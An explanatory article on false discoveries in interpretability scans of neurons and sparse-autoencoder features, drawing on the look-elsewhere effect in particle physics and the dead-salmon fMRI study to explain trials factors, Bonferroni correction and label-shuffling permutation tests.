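# False discoveries from searching many neurons or features: how to tell a real match from the luckiest one

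## What a scan is and why its best match can mislead

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of this work is searching. A researcher picks a behaviour, such as getting a question wrong, measures thousands or even millions of parts while the network does it, and reports the part that matches the behaviour best. But the best of many scores is high even when no part has anything to do with the behaviour. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect. It is a case of what statisticians call selective inference, which means using the same data both to choose what to test and to test it (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*).

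### The parts of a model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. That list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads and neurons do most of the computing inside a layer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each neuron turns the current list for one token into a single number, called its activation.

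Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature has a direction in the model's activation space and an activation on each token, which is zero for most tokens. A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a behaviour. A candidate is anything the search could have reported, such as a neuron, head, feature, direction or whole circuit.

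### A scan, step by step

Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model fails some arithmetic word problems. She runs the model on 200 problems and labels each prompt "failed" or "succeeded". During each run, she also records the activations of all 16,384 features of an SAE on every token.

The prompts differ in length, so she has to reduce each feature's activations to one number per prompt. People usually take the highest value on any token, the average, or the value on the last token. She now has a table with 200 rows and 16,384 columns. She scores every column against the labels, perhaps with a correlation or by counting how often "feature active" coincides with "failed". Then she sorts the scores and looks at the feature with the highest one.

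The last step is to read the winner's description. Public SAEs often come with a short description of each feature, which another language model wrote after seeing the passages where the feature is most active. This description should count for very little, because it played no part in the scoring and a person who already has a winner can connect almost any description to almost any behaviour. For example, "expressions of doubt" fits failure so well that it is hard not to believe, but "long lists of quantities" and "exam questions" would have fitted too, and so would "legal disclaimers" with a bit of effort.

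### The luckiest of 16,384 coins

To judge whether a match means anything, the researcher needs a null hypothesis, which is a precise assumption under which the match would mean nothing. Hers could be that the labels are unrelated to the activations. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as hers if the null hypothesis is true. A false positive is a candidate that passes her threshold even though the null hypothesis is true for it.

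Suppose we replace each feature with a fair coin, flipped once for each of only 20 prompts, with heads standing for "failed". There are 1,048,576 equally likely sequences of 20 flips. One agrees with all the labels, 20 disagree in one place, and 190 disagree in two. So a coin chosen in advance agrees on 18 or more prompts with probability 211 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 5,000, and such a match would be surprising.

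With 16,384 coins, though, an average of about 3.3 will do this well, and the chance that at least one does is 96%. The researcher can truthfully report a coin that matched the outcome on 90% of prompts. Inspecting that coin more closely won't reveal the problem, because its 18 agreements really happened. Her mistake is to judge the result by the odds for a single coin when she picked the best of 16,384.

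Collecting more prompts brings the luckiest score closer to 50%, but the lucky p-value stays about as small. With 200 prompts, the luckiest of 16,384 coins typically agrees on about 128, or 64%. A coin fixed in advance would reach 128 only about once in 22,000 tries, so a researcher who quotes that number will still make a lucky match look real. The smallest of 16,384 p-values will be somewhere around 1 in 16,384 however many prompts there are.

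In physics, the local p-value is the chance under the null that one candidate fixed in advance scores this high, and the global p-value is the chance that the best of all the candidates searched does. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, gave a quick way to estimate the trials factor, which is the global p-value divided by the local one. For 20 flips and a score of 18, the trials factor is nearly 4,800. Real features overlap in ways that coins do not, so the threshold has to be calculated differently, but it is needed for the same reason.

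### Bumps in particle physics

Particle physicists faced this problem decades before anyone scanned a language model. To look for a new particle, they sort collisions by the mass a parent particle would have needed, then check whether any mass has more collisions than expected from the smooth background. They express p-values in standard deviations (σ) of a bell curve. Under the null, an excess of at least 3σ has a probability of about 1 in 740, and one of at least 5σ about 1 in 3.5 million.

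In 1968 the physicist Rosenfeld surveyed the particles that physicists claimed to have found, many of which nobody had managed to confirm. Grosso and colleagues recount his estimate that physicists were producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Noise alone would then produce several 4σ bumps and hundreds of 3σ bumps a year, enough to account for the failed claims. Alvarez made the same point in his Nobel lecture with a story about GAME, a program that mixed an experimenter's real histogram with a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated histograms significant and dismissed the rest, including his own.

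Rosenfeld advised waiting for nearly 5σ, and physics still uses that threshold for a discovery. The threshold is a convention, with a large margin to allow for searches nobody has counted. Physicists can now calculate the correction for a particular search, which Rosenfeld could not do.

A well-known false alarm came from the Large Hadron Collider in 2015. The ATLAS Collaboration (2016), in *Search for resonances in diphoton events at √s=13 TeV*, looked for particles that decay into two photons and found an excess near a mass of 750 GeV. In the search for a spin-0 particle, the excess had a local significance of 3.9σ. The physicists had scanned every mass from 200 to 2,000 GeV and, at each mass, every decay width (roughly, how broad the bump is) up to 10% of the mass. Including wider particles made a large difference, since the excess at 750 GeV reached only 2.9σ for a narrow particle.

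To get the global significance, the ATLAS physicists simulated many experiments containing only background. They ran the same search on each one, with mass, width and signal strength all free, and kept its smallest p-value. Comparing the real result with those p-values reduced the significance from 3.9σ locally to 2.1σ globally. The corresponding probabilities are about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 56, which gives a trials factor of roughly 370. The local probability is almost exactly the same as for the coin with 128 agreements out of 200.

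A result of 1 in 56 is mildly interesting. CMS, the collider's other large general-purpose experiment, also had an excess near the same mass, with a global significance of 1.6σ, which is probably part of why so many people took the bump seriously. Theorists wrote about 500 papers to explain it, according to *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (Commissariat, 2016).

By August 2016 ATLAS had nearly four times as many new collisions as in 2015, and *Search for a high mass diphoton resonance using the ATLAS detector* (2016) reports no significant excess in them. Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* quotes the judgement that a real particle would have pushed the significance past 4σ. With a similar amount of new data, the CMS Collaboration (2016) found nothing near 750 GeV in *Search for high-mass diphoton resonances in proton-proton collisions at 13 TeV*. When CMS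 pooled the two years' data, its 2015 excess fell from a local 2.9σ to 0.8σ. A year later the ATLAS Collaboration (2017), in *Search for new phenomena in high-mass diphoton final states*, had about eleven times the 2015 data and still found no significant deviation.

The largest excess in the CMS data from 2016 was at a new mass, near 620 GeV, with a significance of 2.4σ to 2.7σ locally and under 1σ after correction. In the pooled data from both years, the largest excess was near 1,300 GeV. Some mass always has the largest excess, and when there is no particle, it tends to be a different mass each time. Similarly, if a feature ranks first on one set of prompts but has an ordinary rank on the next, we should suspect that it ranked first by luck.

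A strong result can remain significant after correction. Grosso and colleagues report that when ATLAS announced the Higgs boson, its local significance was 5.9σ and its global significance was 5.1σ. The trials factor was about 100.

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

Functional MRI divides the brain into small blocks, or voxels, and measures a signal related to blood oxygen in each over time. Researchers then test every voxel to see whether its signal differs between doing a task and resting. This has the same structure as a feature scan, with voxels in place of features and the task in place of the behaviour.

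Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, ran such an experiment on a dead, mature Atlantic salmon, 18 inches long. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person must have been feeling. Photographs were on screen for ten seconds at a time, followed by twelve seconds of rest. (Their poster gives 15 photographs. Their later journal version, under the same title, gives 48, in twelve blocks of four.) For each voxel, they compared the signal during photographs with the signal during rest.

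Out of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed at p < 0.001, and several formed a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. If every voxel were noise, about eight should pass at that threshold on average, so 16 is high but not very surprising. The analysis software had smoothed the images, which correlates neighbouring voxels, so false positives tend to appear in clumps. The team had ignored any group smaller than three voxels, a common safeguard at the time, but false positives in clumps of three or more pass that filter.

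They then repeated the test with two standard corrections. One controlled the family-wise error rate, the probability of reporting at least one false match. The other controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported matches that are false. No voxel was significant under either correction at a limit of 0.05, or even at a relaxed limit of 0.25.

The mathematics of multiple testing was already well established, but the salmon study made the common practice of not correcting for multiple comparisons look absurd. Bennett and colleagues checked the 2008 volumes of several journals and found that 74% of the relevant papers in *NeuroImage* had made the correction, as had 60% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 researchers had made it. The salmon study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*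 credits it with changing how the field thinks about correction.

Some brain imagers think their field has lost too much by correcting for multiple tests. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, accept that thousands of tests require an adjustment, but note that a strict threshold also hides real effects. They want published images to show weaker results in fainter colours instead of leaving them blank. That seems right for feature scans too. Readers need to know how far the best match stood above the rest in order to judge it, and a researcher who publishes only that match hides this from them.

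### Three ways a match can be wrong

The coins, the 750 GeV bump and the salmon are all examples of the same error, a match due to chance. An interpretability researcher can rule out chance completely and still be wrong about what she has found.

The arithmetic problems that the model fails might be longer on average. A feature that responds to length would then match failure. A feature that responds to nothing in particular might match it too, if the researcher took the feature's highest value on any token, because a longer prompt has more tokens on which to reach a high value. Length would be a confound, something that varies with the behaviour and explains the match in its place. The association with failure would be real, with a tiny p-value, and would hold up on fresh problems from the same source, but it would come from length rather than from failure itself.

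Or suppose the feature does track how hard the problem is, with length and everything else held equal. The model may carry that information without using it to produce the answer. If the researcher removes the feature's contribution and the model still fails the same problems, the feature is correlated with failure but does not help cause it. The feature could still be useful for predicting failures, but she would be wrong to claim that it explains them.

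*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that chance is the easy part, since standard statistics can deal with it. The paper counts random-weight networks that yield plausible explanations among the field's dead salmon, but it is more concerned with cases where several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. It also warns against claims that the measurements don't support, such as treating the fact that a concept can be read off the activations as evidence that the network computes it. The paper is probably right that these problems are deeper than chance. But chance still has to be ruled out first, because checking a feature for confounds is wasted effort if it matched only by luck.

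The three errors call for different checks. A researcher can guard against chance by setting a threshold that accounts for the number of candidates, shuffling the labels to see what scores arise without any association, correcting the whole list if she reports more than one match, and measuring the best match again on prompts not used to select it. None of these checks will catch a confound. To do that, she needs prompts that differ in the behaviour but are alike in length, topic and anything else that might explain the match. Running the search on a network with random weights also helps, because such a network has learned nothing, so any match in it must come from the text or from luck.

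Only intervention tests a feature's causal effect directly. A researcher can ablate the feature, which removes its contribution from the model's activations, or steer with it, which adds a multiple of its direction to them, and then check whether the behaviour changes. Intervening on one feature chosen beforehand is a single test. Circuit searches often intervene on thousands of components and keep those with the largest effects, so the luckiest-coin problem also applies to them, with causal effects as the scores.

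## Counting what was searched and setting the threshold

A researcher has to count every candidate she would have reported if it had scored best. If she scans one SAE, she has to count all of its features, including the thousands she never looks at. The count determines how high the best score must be before she can rule out luck.

### From one test to many

Suppose she accepts any match with a p-value below *a*, and the null hypothesis is true for all *m* candidates. Each candidate then has probability 1 − *a* of failing to pass. If the candidates are independent, the chance that none of them passes is (1 − *a*)^*m*, so the chance of at least one false match is

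1 − (1 − *a*)^*m*.

With *a* = 0.05 this comes to 5% for one candidate, 51% for 14 and 99.4% for 100.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold *a* by the number of candidates *m*, so a match needs a p-value below *a*/*m*. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability that at least one candidate passes by chance, is then at most the sum of the candidates' separate probabilities of doing so, or *m* × *a*/*m* = *a*. This bound holds even if the candidates are not independent.

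For independent candidates, Bonferroni is almost exact, despite its reputation for being too strict. With 24,576 candidates and *a* = 0.05, the formula above gives a threshold of 2.09 in a million, and Bonferroni gives 2.03 in a million. The statistics notebook *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) explains that adding up the probabilities is exact when no two false matches can happen together, and that independence changes the result very little when each false match is very rare, because two at once are so unlikely. A looser threshold is justified only if the candidates tend to pass together.

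By the same formula, if *m* times the local p-value is far below 1, the global p-value is about *m* times the local one, so the trials factor is about *m*. Otherwise the trials factor is smaller, because the global p-value can't exceed 1. This is why the coin with 18 agreements had a trials factor of about 4,800 even though there were 16,384 coins.

### How slowly the threshold rises

It helps to express each score as *z*, its distance from the average under the null in standard deviations. For a bell curve, the probability of exceeding *z* falls roughly as e^(−*z*²/2). The largest of *m* independent scores tends to land where that probability is about 1/*m*, and solving for *z* gives

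*z* ≈ √(2 ln *m*).

This estimate is a little high for realistic numbers of features (4.5 for 24,576, when the typical maximum is 4.0), but it shows how slowly the maximum grows. The estimate rises by only 41% when the number of candidates goes from a thousand to a million.

This worked example uses 300 independent prompts and 24,576 features, the same numbers as a scan in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026). The paper looked for SAE features that distinguish failures from successes when GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other.

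Suppose none of the features is related to failure, and the researcher scores them by correlation, counting both positive and negative correlations. A correlation of 0.11 is enough to pass p = 0.05, and about 1,229 features will do so by chance. The strongest chance correlation will typically be about 0.24. The Bonferroni threshold is *z* = 4.75, or a correlation of about 0.27. If she searches all 12 of the model's layers, with an SAE of the same size for each, she has 294,912 features, and the threshold rises only to *z* = 5.23, or a correlation of about 0.29.

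A higher threshold also makes real effects easier to miss. Power is the probability that a real effect of a given size passes the threshold. For 80% power, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, which is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors above zero for a single test and 4.75 + 0.84 = 5.59 for this scan. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so the scan needs (5.59/2.80)² ≈ 4 times as many prompts to detect the same effect. For example, 300 prompts would usually detect a true correlation of 0.16 in a single test, but the scan needs about 1,200.

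| Candidates searched | Threshold *z* | Correlation needed with 300 prompts | Prompts needed for 80% power, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 0.16 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 0.23 | 3.1 |
| 24,576 | 4.75 | 0.27 | 4.0 |
| 294,912 | 5.23 | 0.29 | 4.7 |
| 1 million | 5.45 | 0.31 | 5.1 |
| 1 billion | 6.57 | 0.36 | 7.0 |

The method behind the last column comes from Lazzeroni and Ray's *The cost of large numbers of hypothesis tests on power, effect size* (2012). They developed it for genetics, where a study may test a million variants, and found that the required sample size rises fastest over the first few tests. Ten tests need 70% more samples than one, but ten million need only 13% more than one million. Researchers who don't collect more data lose power. An effect with an 80% chance of detection in a single test has a 50% chance among ten tests and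 about a 10% chance among a thousand.

So a rough count is enough, to within about an order of magnitude. Searching 250,000 candidates instead of 25,000 raises the threshold only from 0.27 to 0.29. The serious mistake is to ignore the search and use 0.11, the threshold for a single candidate.

Overestimating the number of independent prompts distorts the threshold more than miscounting the features does. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated their 300 prompts from four sentence templates, 29 names, eight objects and eight locations, so many of the prompts are nearly repeats. If the 300 prompts carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the threshold rises from 0.27 to 0.45. With 300 independent prompts, it would take a search of about 500 trillion features to raise the threshold that far. The bell curve can also be a bad approximation for a feature that is active on only a few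 prompts, which is one reason to shuffle the labels instead of using a formula.

The best match in that scan had a p-value below 1 in 10 billion even after correction for all 24,576 features, so a miscount could not explain it. The match was still misleading because of a confound.

### Choices that multiply the count

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose layer 8 because earlier work had placed important attention heads in later layers and because layer 8's features have well-catalogued descriptions. They averaged each feature over the last three tokens and ranked the features by the difference between their average on failures and their average on successes, in standard deviations. Choices of layer, token positions, averaging method and score add nothing to the count if researchers make them before seeing any scores, but if they try alternatives and keep the best result, each alternative adds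 another scan.

Suppose a researcher tries all 12 layers, three ways of selecting and averaging tokens, two scores, three SAEs per layer, two definitions of failure and two sets of 300 prompts. That makes 864 scans and about 21 million candidates, but it raises the Bonferroni threshold only from 0.27 to about 0.33. Even that threshold is somewhat too strict, since many of the scans will give similar results.

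Analyses that nobody ran are harder to count. A researcher might plan to use each feature's highest activation, notice that a few long prompts dominate the results, and switch to the average. She would report one scan and could defend every decision. But she would have made different decisions if the data had come out differently, and the probability of a false match depends on all the analyses she could have ended up doing. Statisticians call this the garden of forking paths. Rosenfeld had noticed it in particle physics by 1968. Grosso and colleagues recount his remark that, with "a little enthusiasm", physicists could turn a 2σ or 3σ fluctuation into 4σ or 5σ.

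These hidden choices matter most in studies that test few neurons or features. If a researcher tests a single attention head on 300 prompts but tries 20 versions of the analysis, the correct threshold rises from 0.11 to 0.17, whereas trying 20 versions of a scan over 24,576 features raises it only from 0.27 to 0.30. Lazzeroni and Ray likewise conclude that trying alternative models requires little extra correction in a study that already corrects for a million variants. This holds only if the study has made the large correction, so a paper about one neuron may use a threshold that is much too low even though it contains no scan.

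Another hidden choice is when to stop collecting prompts. A researcher who checks the result after every batch and stops as soon as it is significant gets extra chances to get a significant result by luck. Grosso and colleagues point out that the highest significance seen along the way grows extremely slowly, as √(2 ln ln *n*) for *n* observations. The effect is therefore small for a threshold near 5σ but can matter for a lower one.

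She could also count scans by other people, but there is no natural place to stop. A 3σ bump may excite the graduate student who found it but look ordinary to the head of an experiment that runs hundreds of searches. Physicists usually correct for the search in the paper and rely on the 5σ convention to cover the rest. Grosso and colleagues accept that no definition of what to count is right for every purpose, but ask authors to state which one they used. They also advise counting regions that earlier data had excluded, because physicists would still want to claim a strong signal there. Likewise, a feature that a researcher ruled out last month still counts if they would report it today.

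Discarding candidates without looking at the behaviour labels is a legitimate way to reduce the count. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, started with 32,768 features and kept the 512 with the highest average activation before testing any of them against the sentiment of film reviews. With a Bonferroni correction, that would lower the threshold from *z* = 4.81 to 3.90 and reduce the data needed for 80% power by about 30%. However, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, the important feature may be a rare one that this filter discards. Shyamsundar, Smith and Szewc, in *Unaccounted-for look-elsewhere effect in k-fold cross adaptive anomaly searches*, call this the breadth–depth tradeoff, in which a narrower search is more sensitive to what it covers. Keeping the 512 features that correlate best with the labels would not reduce the count, because finding them requires testing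 all 32,768.

### One neuron against many concepts

A researcher can also pick one neuron and ask which concept it matches, instead of asking which neuron matches a behaviour. This is still a search even though she examines only one neuron, because the concepts are now the candidates.

The best-known example is Network Dissection, a method for networks that process images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used images labelled with 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit (a neuron applied at every position in the image), they marked the 0.5% of locations where it was most active. They then computed the intersection over union (IoU) with each concept, which is the area where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the area where at least one of these is true. They labelled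 the unit with the concept that had the highest IoU, if that IoU was above 0.04. AlexNet, one of the networks they studied, has 1,376 such units, so there are about 1.6 million scores, one for each pair of unit and concept.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the IoU cutoff of 0.04 is surprisingly low and that nobody explained it. The cutoff is still well above the chance average, since a unit that is active on 0.5% of locations, independent of the concept, has an expected IoU of at most about 0.005. But the scenes have only 38 example images each on average, while the colours have 59,250, and luck can produce a much higher overlap with a rare concept than with a common one. A single cutoff therefore corresponds to a different local p-value for each concept. Zhou and colleagues had already reported that other cutoffs leave the ranking of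 networks unchanged, which supports their comparisons between networks but doesn't show whether a particular unit detects lamps.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, put the correction into the method. They treat the label as the best-scoring member of a concept set and apply the Bonferroni argument to it. Suppose the score is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of all *m* concepts is then within

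√( ln(2*m*/δ) / 2*n* )

of its true value, where *n* is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points for one concept and 2.3 for 1,197.

The margin depends more on how common a concept is than on how many concepts are searched. Yan and colleagues also give a margin for AUROC, the probability that the unit is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it. With the same 10,000 inputs and 1,197 concepts, that margin is 0.05 for a concept present in half the inputs and 0.73 for one present in a thousandth of them. AUROC runs from 0 to 1, so a margin of 0.73 is useless. Even a tight margin shows only that the chosen concept is nearly the best in the set, and the set may contain no good description of the unit.

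Longer descriptions make the search much larger. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) joins concepts with "and", "or" or "and not" to get labels such as "water and not blue". With 1,197 concepts, there are about 15 billion formulas with three concepts and 10^35 with ten, before removing equivalent ones. That is too many to score, so researchers usually use beam search, which extends only the most promising formulas at each step (*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, 2025). This saves computation, but the researcher still has to count all the formulas the search could have reached.

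In the 2020 paper, allowing up to ten concepts instead of one raised the average best IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. The paper reports this as a statistically significant increase, but a search that includes all the single concepts can't score lower on the same images than a search over those alone. Some of the improvement is probably real. Measuring how far the score rises for a neuron with shuffled activations, or how much of the increase remains on new images, would help show how much. It is also harder to set a threshold from a rough count here. Applying Bonferroni to 10^35 candidates and 300 inputs would put the threshold at a correlation of about 0.63, but the bell curve is not reliable that far out and the formulas overlap enormously. Circuit searches raise the same difficulty.

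Automated labels widen the search further, because a language model can propose any English description. If it writes ten and the researcher keeps the one that scores best, she should count at least ten. But the model had already ruled out countless others that fitted the feature's most active passages less well. The practical solution is to score the description on passages the model did not see.

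Some studies search across many concepts and many features at once. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compared 83 concepts, such as beekeeping and glassblowing, with the 24,576 features of an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which makes about two million pairs. It used eight positive and eight negative prompts for each concept. Seven concepts had a matching feature with a cosine of at least 0.5, where 1 means that two directions are identical and 0 that they are perpendicular. If all the directions were random, the best of two million pairs in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activation space would typically reach only about 0.18, so the seven matches seem too strong to be chance matches between random directions. However, real activations favour some directions over others, so a fairer comparison would use directions computed from prompts split at random.

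### Candidates that overlap

SAE features are not independent. Several may respond to the same word, and then they will match or miss a behaviour together. In Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scan, the average activations of the ten best features differed between failures and successes by 2.66 to 2.93 standard deviations. Ten such similar values would be odd if each feature were picking up something different.

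Bonferroni remains valid when candidates overlap, but it becomes stricter than necessary. The effective number of tests is the number of independent tests that would require the same threshold. If the 24,576 features came in groups of ten near-copies, the effective number would be about 2,458, and the threshold would fall from 0.27 to 0.24. The drop is small because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of tests, which is also why adding candidates raises it only slightly.

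Geneticists often estimate the effective number of independent tests because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. One method, by Li and Ji, calculates it from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. In simulations, *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* found that a Bonferroni correction using this number kept the false positive rate under control on average.

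This method would undercount the tests in a typical feature scan. With 300 prompts, the correlation matrix has at most 299 eigenvalues above zero, however many features there are, so the method would return a few hundred tests at most. But a 299-dimensional space has room for tens of thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, and the best of 24,576 such features would score almost as high by chance as the best of 24,576 independent ones. Shuffling the labels accounts for the overlap between features without requiring an estimate of the effective number of tests.

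Overlap also makes the identity of the top-ranked feature less meaningful. Among features that carry nearly the same information, small chance differences in the prompts determine which one ranks first. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) warns that when a classifier selects a few neurons out of many correlated ones, the selection can predict the behaviour very well even though other neurons would have done as well. With a correct threshold, a researcher can conclude that something in the group matches, but not that feature 17,491 in particular matters.

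### Searching a continuous range

Physicists scanning a range of masses can't count the candidates, because there are infinitely many masses between any two. But the scores at neighbouring masses come mostly from the same collisions, so they rise and fall together. Gross and Vitells used this correlation to estimate the trials factor.

The score, which is the square of the local significance, forms a curve over the mass range. If the curve's highest point is above some level, the curve either started above that level or crossed it on the way up. The global p-value is therefore at most the local p-value plus the expected number of upward crossings. Crossings of a high level are so rare that estimating a 5σ result directly takes around ten million simulated experiments. But Davies had already shown that, for a score like this one, the expected number of crossings falls as e^(−*c*/2), where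 *c* is the level. Gross and Vitells could therefore count crossings at a low level, where they are common, and extrapolate to higher levels.

In their example, 100 simulations of pure background crossed the level 0.5 an average of 4.34 times each. A 5σ result corresponds to a level of 25, where the expected number of crossings is 4.34 × e^(−12.25), or about 1 in 48,000. The local p-value is about 1 in 1.7 million (counting deficits as well as excesses), which gives a trials factor of about 37. At 3σ, the trials factor is about 24.

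The range behaved like about 5.6 independent regions. The trials factor is much larger than that because the search also picks the best mass within each region, which helps more when the fluctuation is larger. According to *Gaussian Process-based calculation of look-elsewhere trials factor* (2022), the approximation works well above roughly 3σ.

A scan over features can't use this shortcut because features have no natural order along which to draw a curve. It applies better to a setting that the researcher adjusts, such as the activation cutoff for counting a feature as "active". Trying every cutoff and keeping the best is a continuous search. In a similar example from Davies, the analyst fits a line that changes slope at an unknown point. Choosing the best point without correcting for the search raised the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to 20.8%.

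Searching over all directions in activation space is far worse. With 768 dimensions and only 300 prompts, there is almost always some direction that separates "failed" from "succeeded" perfectly, even if the labels came from coin flips. Since chance alone can produce a perfect score, no threshold on the score can rule out a lucky match. A researcher who fits a direction this way has to test it on prompts she didn't use to find it.

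## Building the null distribution by shuffling labels

The thresholds in the previous section assume that a feature's score follows a bell curve when the feature has nothing to do with the behaviour. SAE features often break this assumption because they are zero on most tokens and occasionally large. The bell curve tends to be a good approximation near its centre and a poor one far out in the tails. A scan of 24,576 features depends on the tails, because a score passes only if an unrelated feature would score that high by chance less than about 2 times in a million. A researcher can avoid the assumption by shuffling the behaviour labels, repeating the scan, and seeing how high the best score gets by luck.

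### Why textbook p-values fail for sparse features

*ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates chosen features, gives an idea of how sparse features are. For Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it classes a feature as low-density if it is active less than 0.1% of the time and high-density if it is active more than 0.5% of the time. A feature active on 0.1% of tokens would be active in only about six of 300 20-token prompts.

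Suppose 61 of the 300 prompts are failures, as in the GPT-2 scan by Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, and all six prompts on which the feature is active are among them. By luck, we would expect 1.22 failures among the six, with a standard deviation of 0.98. Six failures is 4.89 standard deviations above that average, which on a bell curve has a probability of 1 in a million, low enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold. But the exact probability of drawing six failures in a row is 61/300 × 60/299 × … × 56/295, or about 1 in 17,000. If all 24,576 features were this sparse, one or two of them would probably do this well by luck.

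*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses this kind of bell-curve p-value to find which of 16,384 features are active unusually often on a chosen set of protein sequences. This works well for features that are active on many sequences, but for features that are rarely active, the exact probability is safer and easy to compute.

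Other textbook tests err in the opposite direction. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi used Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups vary equally. If our feature has an activation of 1 on its six prompts, their version gives a p-value of about 0.013, over 200 times too high.

Geneticists have the same trouble with rare variants. Schwantes-An, Sung and colleagues (2016), in *Type I error rates of rare single nucleotide variants are inflated*, simulated traits with no genetic cause and tested them against 313,340 real variants from 1,943 people. When the trait was skewed and the variant occurred only once in the sample, false positives were 8 times as common as expected at a threshold of 1 in 1,000, and more than 150 times as common at 1 in 100,000. There was no excess when the trait followed a bell curve, or when the team converted the skewed trait to ranks and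 mapped those onto a bell curve. An interpretability researcher could use the same conversion if she measures the model's behaviour with a skewed score, such as its loss on each prompt.

Collecting more prompts helps, but slowly. In *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap calibration be applied?*, Fan, Hall and Yao proved that t-tests on skewed data keep the right overall error rate only if the logarithm of the number of tests grows more slowly than the cube root of the sample size. Squaring the number of candidates doubles its logarithm, so it requires roughly eight times as many prompts.

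### The max-statistic permutation test

Westfall and Young devised a test that needs no formula for the tails. For a feature scan, it works like this:

1. Score every feature against the real labels and record the highest score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the prompts, leaving the activations alone. There are still 61 failures, but they now belong to random prompts.
3. Score every feature against the shuffled labels and record only the highest score.
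4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *B* times.
5. Count how many of the *B* shuffled maxima are at least as high as the real one.

The shuffled maxima form the null distribution, which is the range of best scores that a scan of these features on these prompts produces when the labels are unrelated to the prompts. The ATLAS physicists calculated their global significance in much the same way, but they had to simulate collisions, whereas shuffling uses only the data the researcher already has.

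The shuffled maxima account for the number of features without a separate count, because the search is repeated across all of them after each shuffle. They also account for overlap between features. Each prompt keeps its whole row of activations, so two features that respond to the same word stay correlated after the shuffle. If the researcher pasted nine extra copies of every feature into her table, the Bonferroni threshold would rise but the shuffled maxima would not change. If she added features that respond to new things, the maxima would rise to reflect the added chances of a lucky match.

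As the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* points out, a scan produces at least one false match exactly when the highest score among the unrelated features passes the threshold. So if she uses one threshold for every feature on her list, set at the level that only 5% of shuffled maxima exceed, the family-wise error rate is 5%. According to *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall-Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011), this guarantee still holds when some features are related to the behaviour, provided each feature's score depends only on its own activations and the labels. The paper also proves that, as the number of tests grows, no other single threshold has noticeably more power at the same error rate, assuming that features overlap only within fairly small groups and that real associations are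 rare.

The test takes little compute for an ordinary scan because the model doesn't have to run again. Correlating 24,576 features with 300 labels takes about 7 million multiplications, so a laptop can do a thousand shuffles in seconds. For scans that take much more compute, *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2016) compares several shortcuts, such as doing only a few shuffles or fitting a curve to the tail of the null distribution.

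After every shuffle, the researcher must repeat any choice she made by looking at the labels. If she tried three ways of averaging over tokens and kept the best, she must try all three on each shuffle and keep whichever does best there. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does this for a multi-stage selection procedure, using the same shortlist sizes, search budget and thresholds in every shuffled run as in the real one.

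*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) selected four attention heads in Gemma 4 31B by ablation, and all four were among the top 38 of 192 heads on a text-copying score. Shuffling the scores among the heads gave a p-value of 0.0013. When each shuffle also included picking the best of three scores and three cutoffs, the p-value rose about tenfold to 0.0133, which is still below 0.05.

### The smallest possible p-value

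If *b* of the *B* shuffled maxima are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *b*) / (*B* + 1).

The extra 1 counts the real labels, which under the null are one more random arrangement. The real maximum is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 maxima, so the chance that it comes in the top *b* + 1 is (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the proof and its conditions.

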